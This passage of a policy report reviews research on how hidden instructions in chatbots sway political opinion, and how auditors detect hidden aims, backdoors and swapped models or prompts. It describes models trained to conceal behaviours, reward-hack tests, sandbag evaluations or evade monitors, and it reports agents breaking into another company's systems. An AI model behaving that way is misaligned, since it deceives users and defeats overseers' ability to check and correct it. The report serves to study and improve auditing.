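
The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift was 15.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most persuasive features they tested would move the average person 15.9 points. In a follow-up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

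The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive, and several of them would be hard to recognise from a disclosure. The most persuasive prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and someone reading it on a company's website might approve of it. With that prompt, the model moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that said only "Be as persuasive as you can". Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

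Training affected persuasiveness more than tailoring did. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed the training, and the experiment used the same prompts for both. The later version also made considerably more false claims.

In another test, the researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. An operator could do this without changing the chatbot's prompt or weights, because the selection happens after the chatbot writes the candidate replies.

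Fact-checking would miss most of this persuasion. About 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, but the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An operator could probably achieve most of the effect by selecting true facts that favor one side.

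### Candidates people already know

A voter who has chosen a presidential candidate should be harder to persuade than someone with no firm view on a housing policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether a model could persuade voters during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A further experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics.

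Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations, which lasted only three to five rounds, moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, similar to the result in Britain.

But participants in these election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the influence wasn't hidden. A secretly slanted chatbot might be more persuasive because its users aren't on guard, or less persuasive because an operator that wants to avoid attention can't have it campaign for a candidate in every reply. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

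### A slanted source of information

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the situation that disclosure rules are meant to address. The researchers gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and told them only that they would be using AI language models. They created the slant by adding hidden text to each message, much as an operator adds a system prompt.

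In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They used the chatbot much like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% wanted the model's opinion. Even so, compared with members of their own party who got the neutral model, Democrats who got the conservative model became more favourable to conservative policies, and Republicans who got the liberal model became less favourable.

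On policies that liberals usually support, however, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people in both parties to the left. A model can influence people without a partisan instruction, as the uninstructed farm agent also suggests.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed the model's comments on it and revised it. Democrats with the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points (plausible range 2.4 to 9.0) and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

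The three versions used broadly similar persuasive techniques but differed in emphasis. The conservative version focused on safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal version focused on fairness and vulnerable people, though neither emphasis would look strange in a single answer.

Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, and people may hold weaker views on covenant marriage than on abortion. But the experiment shows that, in an average of just five exchanges, a hidden political instruction can change the opinions of people who are only looking for information.

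### Suggestions inside the user's own writing

A chatbot can also influence people while it helps them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue one side. Those writers' posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side.

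Two later experiments, published in Science Advances in March 2026, found the same with autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as a person types. The experiments had 2,582 participants, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* (2026), and the participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most were unaware of the bias and its influence on them, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*.

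AI writing help also reaches people who never use the chatbot. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which was which thought the writers sounded more opinionated when they had used AI. In another test with 8,798 readers, AI writing was more persuasive the more it misrepresented the writer. The researchers weren't testing a deliberate slant, but an operator that introduced one could reach voters through letters and posts signed by its users.

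### Does it help to tell people?

Disclosure is supposed to deter companies from slanting their chatbots and to help users discount what a slanted chatbot tells them. Few experiments have tested whether it helps users do this, and their results conflict.

The autocomplete researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes, as the researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American.

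Fisher and colleagues found something similar among people who noticed the bias for themselves. About 54% of participants with a slanted model correctly said afterwards that it was biased, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This is weaker evidence than a test of warnings, because the researchers didn't choose at random who noticed. The people who noticed may have received more blatantly biased answers, which would have influenced them more if they hadn't noticed. The groups were also small. People who said they knew more about AI than average seemed to resist the bias better, but this too was only a correlation.

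Participants in the election experiments knew what the AI was trying to do and were still swayed, so awareness doesn't make people immune to persuasion. The experiments can't show how much more the same people would have been swayed if they hadn't known.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (August 2026) reports a more encouraging experimental result. Telling some participants that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them about a policy reduced its persuasive effect by 6.83 points (plausible range 4.40 to 9.26) compared with a group that didn't get the notice. A notice that only identified the source as AI didn't produce the same result. That is a warning for lawmakers, because an "AI-generated" label is much easier to require than a statement of what the AI is for.

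The experiment also suggests why the notice worked. People who knew the chatbot's purpose argued back more, rather than simply leaving early. They also found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. They thought less of the campaign behind it too, so an operator that had to show such a notice would lose goodwill even among users it still persuaded. The researchers found no sign that the notice worked only on people who already opposed the policy.

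The notice may have worked where warnings about autocomplete failed because it was more informative. A warning that an AI may be biased applies to every chatbot and doesn't tell readers what to do, whereas readers who know that a chatbot is campaigning for a policy know which claims to doubt. The setting may also matter, because it is easier to argue with a chatbot's message than with half a sentence that one has just accepted as one's own. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and with so few experiments, the difference could also come from the choice of topics or participants.

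The successful notice was also very different from what most disclosure rules would provide. Participants got it as part of the experiment, and it stated the chatbot's purpose. Most users will never open a published system prompt. Suppose 5% of a slanted chatbot's users hear about a suspicious line in its prompt, and the news works as well on them as the notice did in the experiment. The average reduction across all users would be:

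0.05 × 6.83 ≈ 0.34 points

So publication by itself would barely protect users, unless journalists publicized the line widely or the company had to display it beside the chat box. Even if users saw the line, the evidence covers only a chatbot with an openly stated purpose. No experiment in this section showed people the actual instruction behind a slanted chatbot and measured whether they discounted its answers correctly. They might ignore the instruction, or reject accurate answers along with the slanted ones.

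Herdagdelen and colleagues didn't test disclosure either, though their trial would suit such a test. They could tell half the analysts which option the agent was instructed to favour, and see how far the 72 points fell. The researchers suggest that agents could make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. These changes might help more than a notice, because they would also work against an unintended lean that nobody knew to disclose.

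### From a survey to an electorate

A 9.4-point shift is an average change on an agreement scale, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. A person who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy and will probably still vote against it, while a person who moves from 48 to 52 may vote differently. The same average shift could therefore involve many changed votes or almost none.

The experiments also ensure that people have the conversation, which may not happen in real life. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who could leave after two exchanges but on average stayed for seven. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to have a long, demanding argument about politics with a chatbot. Outside the experiment, people also hear from friends, newspapers, campaigns and perhaps a rival chatbot with a different slant.

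A rough formula for a referendum shows how much depends on these things:

votes changed = voters × share who use the chatbot × share of those who discuss the referendum with it × share of those whose vote changes × share of changes that last

Take ten million voters, of whom 30% use the slanted chatbot. Suppose 20% of those users discuss the referendum with it, 3% of these change their vote, and 36% of the changes last until polling day. Then:

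10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.03 × 0.36 ≈ 6,500

Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by about 13,000 votes, or 0.13% of the electorate. That would matter only in an extremely close vote. The shift would be larger if the operator introduced the slant in the final week, when 60% of users are asking about the referendum, and 5% of them changed their vote with no time for the effect to fade. That would change 90,000 votes and shift the margin by 1.8 points, enough to decide quite a few referendums.

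These numbers are invented, except for the 36%, which comes from the British follow-up, and the two results differ by a factor of about fourteen. The experiments provide good evidence that a conversation can change minds and that part of the change lasts. They provide very little evidence about how many people would have such conversations with a slanted chatbot, or how many would vote differently afterwards.

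The experiments might also understate the danger, because they mostly measured one or two conversations, while a regular user might have hundreds in a year with the same chatbot, on subjects where each small slant points the same way. The effects could add up, or people could get used to the chatbot's views and start to ignore them. The follow-ups lasted about a month and can't show which of these happens. A longer experiment would have to keep thousands of people on a secretly slanted chatbot through a real campaign, which would be hard to justify.

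## Laboratory tests of whether auditors find hidden aims

An auditor starts with a finished model and has to work out whether someone has trained an aim into it. Real cases can't show how good auditors are at this, because nobody knows how many aims they have missed. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model themselves, give the model to people or AI systems that haven't been told what the behaviour is, and count how often they find it.

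### Four teams and one model

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model that had learned to aim for high scores from the systems that rate its answers in training. Three of the teams discovered this aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team failed, and it could only send questions through an API (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

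This suggests that access matters, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the restricted team a quarter of the time. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because the successful teams had both. A team could in principle have found the answer by reading the data, without looking inside the model.

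Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that asking the model directly about its aims had a 0% success rate in that study, whereas methods that read the model's internal activity could recover the aim. In another game from 2025, auditors with black-box access couldn't identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

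Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the team with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which it rarely admits to, and there are four versions of each behaviour. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, expressing scepticism about AI regulation when someone brings up a specific law, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Others have nothing to do with politics, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on.

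The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI system judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

With nothing but ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The table compares this with some of the tools.

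| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success | What the auditor must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Send messages and set a system prompt |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% | Send text without the chat format |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% | Make the model write the user's side of the conversation |
| Batches of answers with a fixed opening (prefilling) | 51.6% | Write the first words of the model's answer |
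| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% | Run long test conversations |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Alter the model's internal activity |

The three best tools are black-box tools, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second AI system writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, and the investigator reads the results. They work because a model trained to conceal things in its answers may conceal less when doing another task. For example, when Sheshadri and colleagues made one model write the user's messages, it repeatedly produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism.

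The scoring was generous because the investigator could make ten guesses and every model had a hidden aim. A real auditor may be examining a model without one, and would have to explain any false accusations to its developer.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest of the four groups and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58.0% therefore comes largely from models whose hidden aims were fairly easy to find.

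### Why looking inside helped less

The white-box tools let the investigator examine or alter a model's internal activity. One split the activity into features with readable labels, and another used a separate AI system to describe it in words. Others pushed the activity in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty, and showed how the answer changed. These tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered success by 3 or 4 points compared with chat alone on the models trained most effectively not to confess.

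The extra information hurt because the investigator had limited time and used it up following bad clues. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator went looking for those.

An investigator could also fail to follow up on a good clue. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The feature tool correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that recognising evidence for a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right suspicion.

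The design of the tools probably mattered as well. Three of the white-box tools showed the model's activity on the same 50 general prompts, whatever the investigator suspected. A preference for Russia may barely register while a model is answering a general question about its goals. The batch tools generated new inputs based on a hint from the investigator. The experiment compared particular tools, so it is weaker evidence about the value of access itself. Anyone who holds the weights can also use all the black-box tools.

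The white-box tools did have some successes. The investigator found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the feature tool, and 14 with the tool that describes activity in words. But with the best batch tools, it found the opposition in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between useful clues and successful audits to narrow as investigators become more capable. Models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 can now do the investigating, so these success rates may well be out of date. But the models under investigation have also become more capable, and a behaviour that develops gradually throughout training may be harder to find than one researchers added at the end.

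### Black-box tools that customers can't use

The three best tools all need access that an ordinary conversation doesn't allow, and a closed product may offer little of it even to developers. Anthropic's developer interface is an example. According to its reference page, *Create a Message*, developers can set their own system prompt, as the investigator did. The page also describes prefilling, but warns that some models return an error. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are among them, and Anthropic tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Anthropic describes the interface for the current model, Fable 5.2, as largely the same.

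Prompting Claude with raw text is no longer an option either. In 2025 Anthropic called its text-completion interface a legacy product that future models wouldn't support. The reference page also lists no way to make Claude write the user's messages.

These restrictions can have reasons unrelated to auditing. An auditor might want to edit earlier parts of a conversation to see how the model reacts, but in certain conversations Fable 5.2 returns an error when a developer has done this. Anthropic says this is meant to make it harder for others to train their own models on Claude's output. An honest auditor and a company copying Claude are hard to tell apart by their requests, because both send large numbers of unusual ones.

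An outsider testing Claude is therefore closer to the 35.5% than to the 58.0%. People who use only the website have even less access, because they can't replace the operator's system prompt. Anyone with a downloaded model can use all three tools. Open weights may help auditors more by letting them put any text into the model than by letting them look inside it.

It is unclear how much the freedom helps. Without the batches, the same three tools succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test batches of ordinary chat questions, which any customer could send and which might have produced some of the same gain.

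### Access, questions and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked in November 2026 what an auditor should request from a company, given that companies resist handing over their models. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large a program it used to analyse the results. They ran every combination 64 times to separate real effects from luck.

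| Task | Models audited | What helped most | What helped little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger program | Seeing inside |
| Detect a developer who reports a false response | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing inside | More than about 100 questions, or a larger program |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first internal layer the auditor can see | Deeper layers, or a larger program |

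In the first task, the auditor estimates the difference between a model's average outputs for two groups. The outputs already contain this information, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. Raising the number of questions from 4 to 100 usually cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. An ordinary political lean is also an average over many answers, which suggests that newspapers and universities can measure it reasonably well without the weights if the company lets them ask enough questions.

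Manipulation in the second task means cheating the auditor, not influencing users. The auditor submits one input, and the developer secretly returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored detection by the chance that the auditor ranks a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one:

score = P(suspicion of a false response > suspicion of an honest response)

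An auditor that guesses scores 0.5, and one that detects perfectly scores 1. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of how many questions they asked or how large their programs were. Seeing the model's numerical confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, seeing the internal layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05.

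These were tiny models that took five numbers as input and answered yes or no, and such an answer reveals almost nothing about the question. A paragraph about tariffs reveals much more, so a chatbot company couldn't simply substitute the answer to another question. But it could substitute a more balanced answer to the same question, and an auditor who relies on the company's replies might not notice. Running the weights would let the auditor see the model's answers directly.

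In the third task, seeing one internal layer raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Asking more questions didn't fully make up for not seeing a layer. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. This could reassure companies, since showing an auditor one layer reveals far less than handing over the model.

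The lie detector learned to recognise only one kind of lie. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds that weren't in its training data, and on one of those it did no better than guessing for two of the models. More access sometimes made this worse. Someone looking for a hidden political aim won't usually know what form the deception takes, and there may be no lie to detect. The agent that swayed analysts in Anthropic's farming experiment had been told to stay honest.

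### Changing the model's mind about who is asking

Auditors usually test a model for bias by changing a word in the input, such as "male" to "female", and checking whether the decision changes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, made the change inside the model. They first found the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to gender. Then they removed the applicant's gender from a loan application, moved the activity along that direction in small steps, and recorded the decision at each step:

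sensitivity = change in the model's decision ÷ distance moved

A sensitivity of zero means the decision doesn't depend on gender. The experiments covered gender or race in four simulated tasks (criminal trials, credit, university admissions and medical questions) and used open models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

In the credit task, changing the stated gender shifted Llama 3.1's ratings by less than one percentage point. The internal test gave a score of about 5, with men more likely to be rated a bad risk. The two scores are in slightly different units, but the gap was large enough that the researchers looked further. When they replaced the stated gender with first names that are almost always male or almost always female, the difference rose to 4.3 points, which showed a real bias that the usual test of changing the stated gender had missed.

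A customer with no access to the weights could have found most of the bias by running the test with names. The internal test's advantage was that nobody had to think of names first. In the admissions and medical tasks, both methods mostly found differences below 1%, so the internal test doesn't flag bias in every task.

The internal test's scores can still vary a great deal. For a model specialised in law, it measured a racial bias in convictions of 19.7 when the researchers derived the direction for race from one set of texts, and 4.6 when they used another. The black-box results were more erratic, with slightly more convictions for Black defendants when dialect indicated race and far fewer when the prompt stated it.

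The same method might show whether a chatbot's advice depends on which party it infers the user supports, even if the user never mentions politics, but Cyberey and colleagues didn't try this. An auditor would also have to decide to test for party, as the researchers did for gender and race, and would miss an aim that nobody thought of.

### Knowing what to look for

The same difficulty limits the search for secret loyalties in models, which worry people who fear AI-assisted coups. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits of models with such a loyalty revealed little unless the auditor already knew whom the model served, and even then they did not reveal much.

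An auditor checking a chatbot for political influence has a fairly short list of possible beneficiaries. Before an election, the auditor can test the chatbot on every party and serious candidate, and on the company's owner and largest customers. The list gets much longer if the beneficiary could be a foreign ministry, a mining company or a senator's donor.

Training data can supply the missing name. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the set, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. At about 6% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. Even at about 3%, a person could read the three top-rated conversations in a few minutes, and the planted one would have prompted an investigation.

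The numbers are very small. A sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12 planted examples, so the monitor's top rating caught fewer than half of them. The planted examples were also openly alarming because they encouraged extreme and harmful acts, whereas a conversation that describes one party's tax plan a little too warmly wouldn't look alarming to anyone. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

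An auditor also needs to read enough of the data. If a fraction f of the conversations are planted, a random sample of n will include at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one conversation in 10,000 is planted, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one. An auditor would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. An AI monitor can easily read that many, but only if the company provides them. The summaries that California and the EU require list types of data without including the conversations a monitor would need to read.

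### A mathematical limit on audits

Better tools may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a company paid to train a customer's classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, could leave a backdoor in it. The classifier behaves normally, but anyone who knows the secret can change its decision on any input by altering the input slightly.

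Undetectable has an exact meaning here. For every test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time:

P(test flags the model with the backdoor) − P(test flags an honest model) ≈ 0

In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing. There are two versions of the result, and they rest on different assumptions.

The black-box version applies to any model, provided the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. It assumes that some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Digital signatures, which online banking relies on, depend on the same assumption.

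The white-box version holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers only a simple family of models. It also assumes that no efficient program can find a certain kind of faint pattern, one that involves only a few of the many variables in a dataset. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also notes that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A chatbot's model has dozens of layers, and its weights come from training on text.

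A later proof extends the theory to language models, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the cryptography this proof needs as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors in deep networks that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

These theorems matter less for public debate than they may seem to. Such a backdoor does nothing until someone sends a specially altered input, and people who ask about the minimum wage don't send one. To influence millions of people, a model has to slant its answers to ordinary questions, and testers can measure those answers. However, the operator adds its own text to every conversation and could include the trigger there, which is a good reason to open prompts and weights to inspection together.

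The theorems do mean that no audit can certify a model as free of hidden aims. A clean result was fairly weak evidence in any case. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit finds 58% of such aims and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model with a clean audit still has one is:

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

If an audit detects only 22% of hidden aims, as in AuditBench's hardest group, finding nothing lowers the chance that a model has one only from 10% to 8%.

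### What to open, and to whom

Releasing the weights to everyone gives criminals access to them, but it also gives auditors every tool in these studies except the training data. It brings in more people with different suspicions, which helps when the hardest step is thinking of the right suspicion. Different methods also catch different things. In AuditBench, the investigator noticed a model's excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and 41 with Petri's transcripts, but Petri made the investigator worse at noticing another model's concern for animals.

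Auditors would also benefit from access to the model as it was before fine-tuning, which some developers of open models publish too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training much better than agents that could only ask questions. AuditBench included no tool of this kind, so its white-box results may understate what an auditor could do with both versions.

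Vetted auditors could get most of the same benefits without a copy of the weights. The company could build them an interface that accepts raw text, lets them write the start of an answer and shows at least one internal layer. It would probably have to lift the protections against copying for the auditors' accounts. If the auditors suspected the company of faking its responses, they would need to see further inside the model or run it themselves.

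Training data is what companies now disclose least, and these studies give a reasonable case for asking for more of it. The other methods failed when auditors had no suspect to begin with, and reading the data helps because it doesn't require one. The data can also be evidence of intent, because hundreds of written examples praising one minister are harder to explain as an accident than a model whose answers favor him. Publishing all the data would expose private conversations and copyrighted books. A company could instead let an auditor run a monitor over it on the company's own computers and take away only the suspicious passages. But the evidence that the data helps comes from one game in which the teams also had the weights, and from a few flagged conversations in one experiment, and Goyal and colleagues didn't test whether it helps.

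The terms a vetted auditor works under may matter as much as the auditor's tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under those terms, an investigator who suspected a political slant couldn't have tested the model for it and would have had no right to publish the findings.

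## Checking that the published model and prompt are the ones in use

Model audits and published prompts protect users only if the company uses the audited model and the published prompt in its chatbot. The line that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was missing from the prompts xAI had published, and another company could leave out a line on purpose. Outsiders can look for a mismatch without anyone's permission by comparing the chatbot's answers with those the published model and prompt produce. Stronger checks need the company's help, and one of them also needs the chip maker's.

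### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and its system prompt. A tester can run that model with that prompt, put the same questions to the live service, and test whether both sets of answers could have come from one distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, score the similarity of two answers to the same question by counting the positions where they match. They then calculate a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

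MMD = average similarity within the published model's answers + average similarity within the live answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, an answer is about as similar to the other set as to its own, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero.

Say the question is what a higher minimum wage would do to employment. The published model answers "It may fall" and "It may rise", and the live service answers "It will fall" twice. The published answers match each other in two positions and the live ones in three. The four pairs across the sets match in 2, 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.5:

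MMD = 2 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 2

To judge whether 2 is large, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates. There are only three ways to split four answers into two pairs. The real split gives 2 and the others give −1, so chance would produce a result this large one time in three. With 250 answers on each side, the tester can try a thousand random shuffles and conclude that the sets differ if fewer than 5% give an MMD as large as the real one.

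With about that many answers, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights. It also had a better than even chance of detecting that a small Llama model had been retrained on 1,000 examples, even when the test questions were unrelated to the training. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 didn't match the weights Meta had released.

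A company can evade the test if it expects to be tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model. A company could also recognise likely test questions and answer them with the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a better test for partial swaps. It scores how unlikely each live answer is under the published model and counts the extreme scores. In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests costing under $0.16 gave the test at least a 69% chance of detecting a swap of one request in ten. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But it never detected the swap in one realistic setting, where an older version of the same model answered a tenth of the requests.

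These tests serve customers who want the model they paid for and don't care much about the system prompt. Honest services often add their own prompts, and *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that this made the MMD test wrongly flag them 67% of the time. The paper instead identifies a model by which of several equivalent tools it picks, which cuts the rate to 7%. *API-TAIL* also treats a default system prompt as legitimate variation. Anyone looking for a secret political instruction needs a test that reacts to the prompt.

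*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a test by Levin and colleagues for whether a service uses a particular prompt. The tester asks each question several times under two prompts and converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The tester averages the vectors for each prompt and measures the angle between the two averages. Repeatedly shuffling the answers between the prompts and remeasuring the angle shows whether the original angle is larger than chance would produce.

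In one experiment, the hidden prompt told a model to let a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning it. Although the questions were about politics in general, the test detected 185 of 186 such prompts across three models. Kröger and Barkett also wrote a conservative Christian version of Grok 4's lengthy published prompt. The test detected it in all 37 trials and produced no false positives in 13 trials with the original.

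The test detects almost any edit, even a typo in the prompt, so someone still has to read the answers and decide whether they have become slanted. A tester who checks one chatbot daily at the 5% significance level should also expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), even if the operator changes nothing. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

The larger problem is that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have closed weights, so testers have no copy to compare with. Kröger and Barkett compare a service with its own earlier answers, which can't reveal a slant present from the start. A tester could instead give the published prompt to the company's developer interface and compare its answers with the website's. But websites and developer interfaces already differ for reasons outsiders can't identify, so a mismatch would prove little. A match would also be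 weak evidence, because it covers only the answers in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the MMD test on resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as a certificate for this reason.

### A record that nobody can quietly rewrite

A company can use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text, to make its published history hard to falsify. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code whatever the text's length. Changing one comma gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. If a company publishes a prompt's code on the day it starts using the prompt, it can't later present a different text as that day's version.

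Linking the entries protects the whole sequence:

new code = hash(previous code, date, prompt, random number)

Altering the entry for June would change every later code, so anyone with an old copy of the list would notice. Without the random number hashed with the prompt, someone who suspected one of ten possible prompts could hash all ten and look for a match. Because the random number prevents this, the company can publish the code at once and the text later, for example after announcing a tool that the prompt mentions. It can hash a weights file in the same way.

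Publishing these codes takes almost no work, and outsiders don't have to trust anyone as long as several of them keep copies. But a code proves only that the company had the text when it published the code. xAI could have published a code for its incomplete prompt in July 2025 and then truthfully shown that it hadn't edited the file. A company could also publish codes for a neutral prompt and a slanted one, and later reveal only the neutral text. A disclosure rule would need a single list of codes for each product, with a deadline for revealing the text behind every code. It would also need some way to connect the codes with the answers people get.

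### Chips that sign for their software

Some processors can link the published model and prompt to the ones in use by running software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user's app can check the signature, compare the measurement with the company's published codes, and send the question only if they match. On Nvidia's systems, the graphics chip (GPU), which does most of a model's arithmetic, supplies its own signed report.

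The slowdown is small. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an Nvidia H100 ran 15% slower with one request at a time, but under 3% slower with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured slowdowns of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the signed reports added nothing to the overhead of the sealed environment. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a single chip. The leading chatbots' models need many chips, and Nvidia's Blackwell systems can encrypt the links between them.

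This method requires users to trust the chip maker instead of the chatbot company. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that users must then rely on the maker's keys and built-in software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. The paper also notes that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. This is a serious gap because Google runs Gemini on TPUs.

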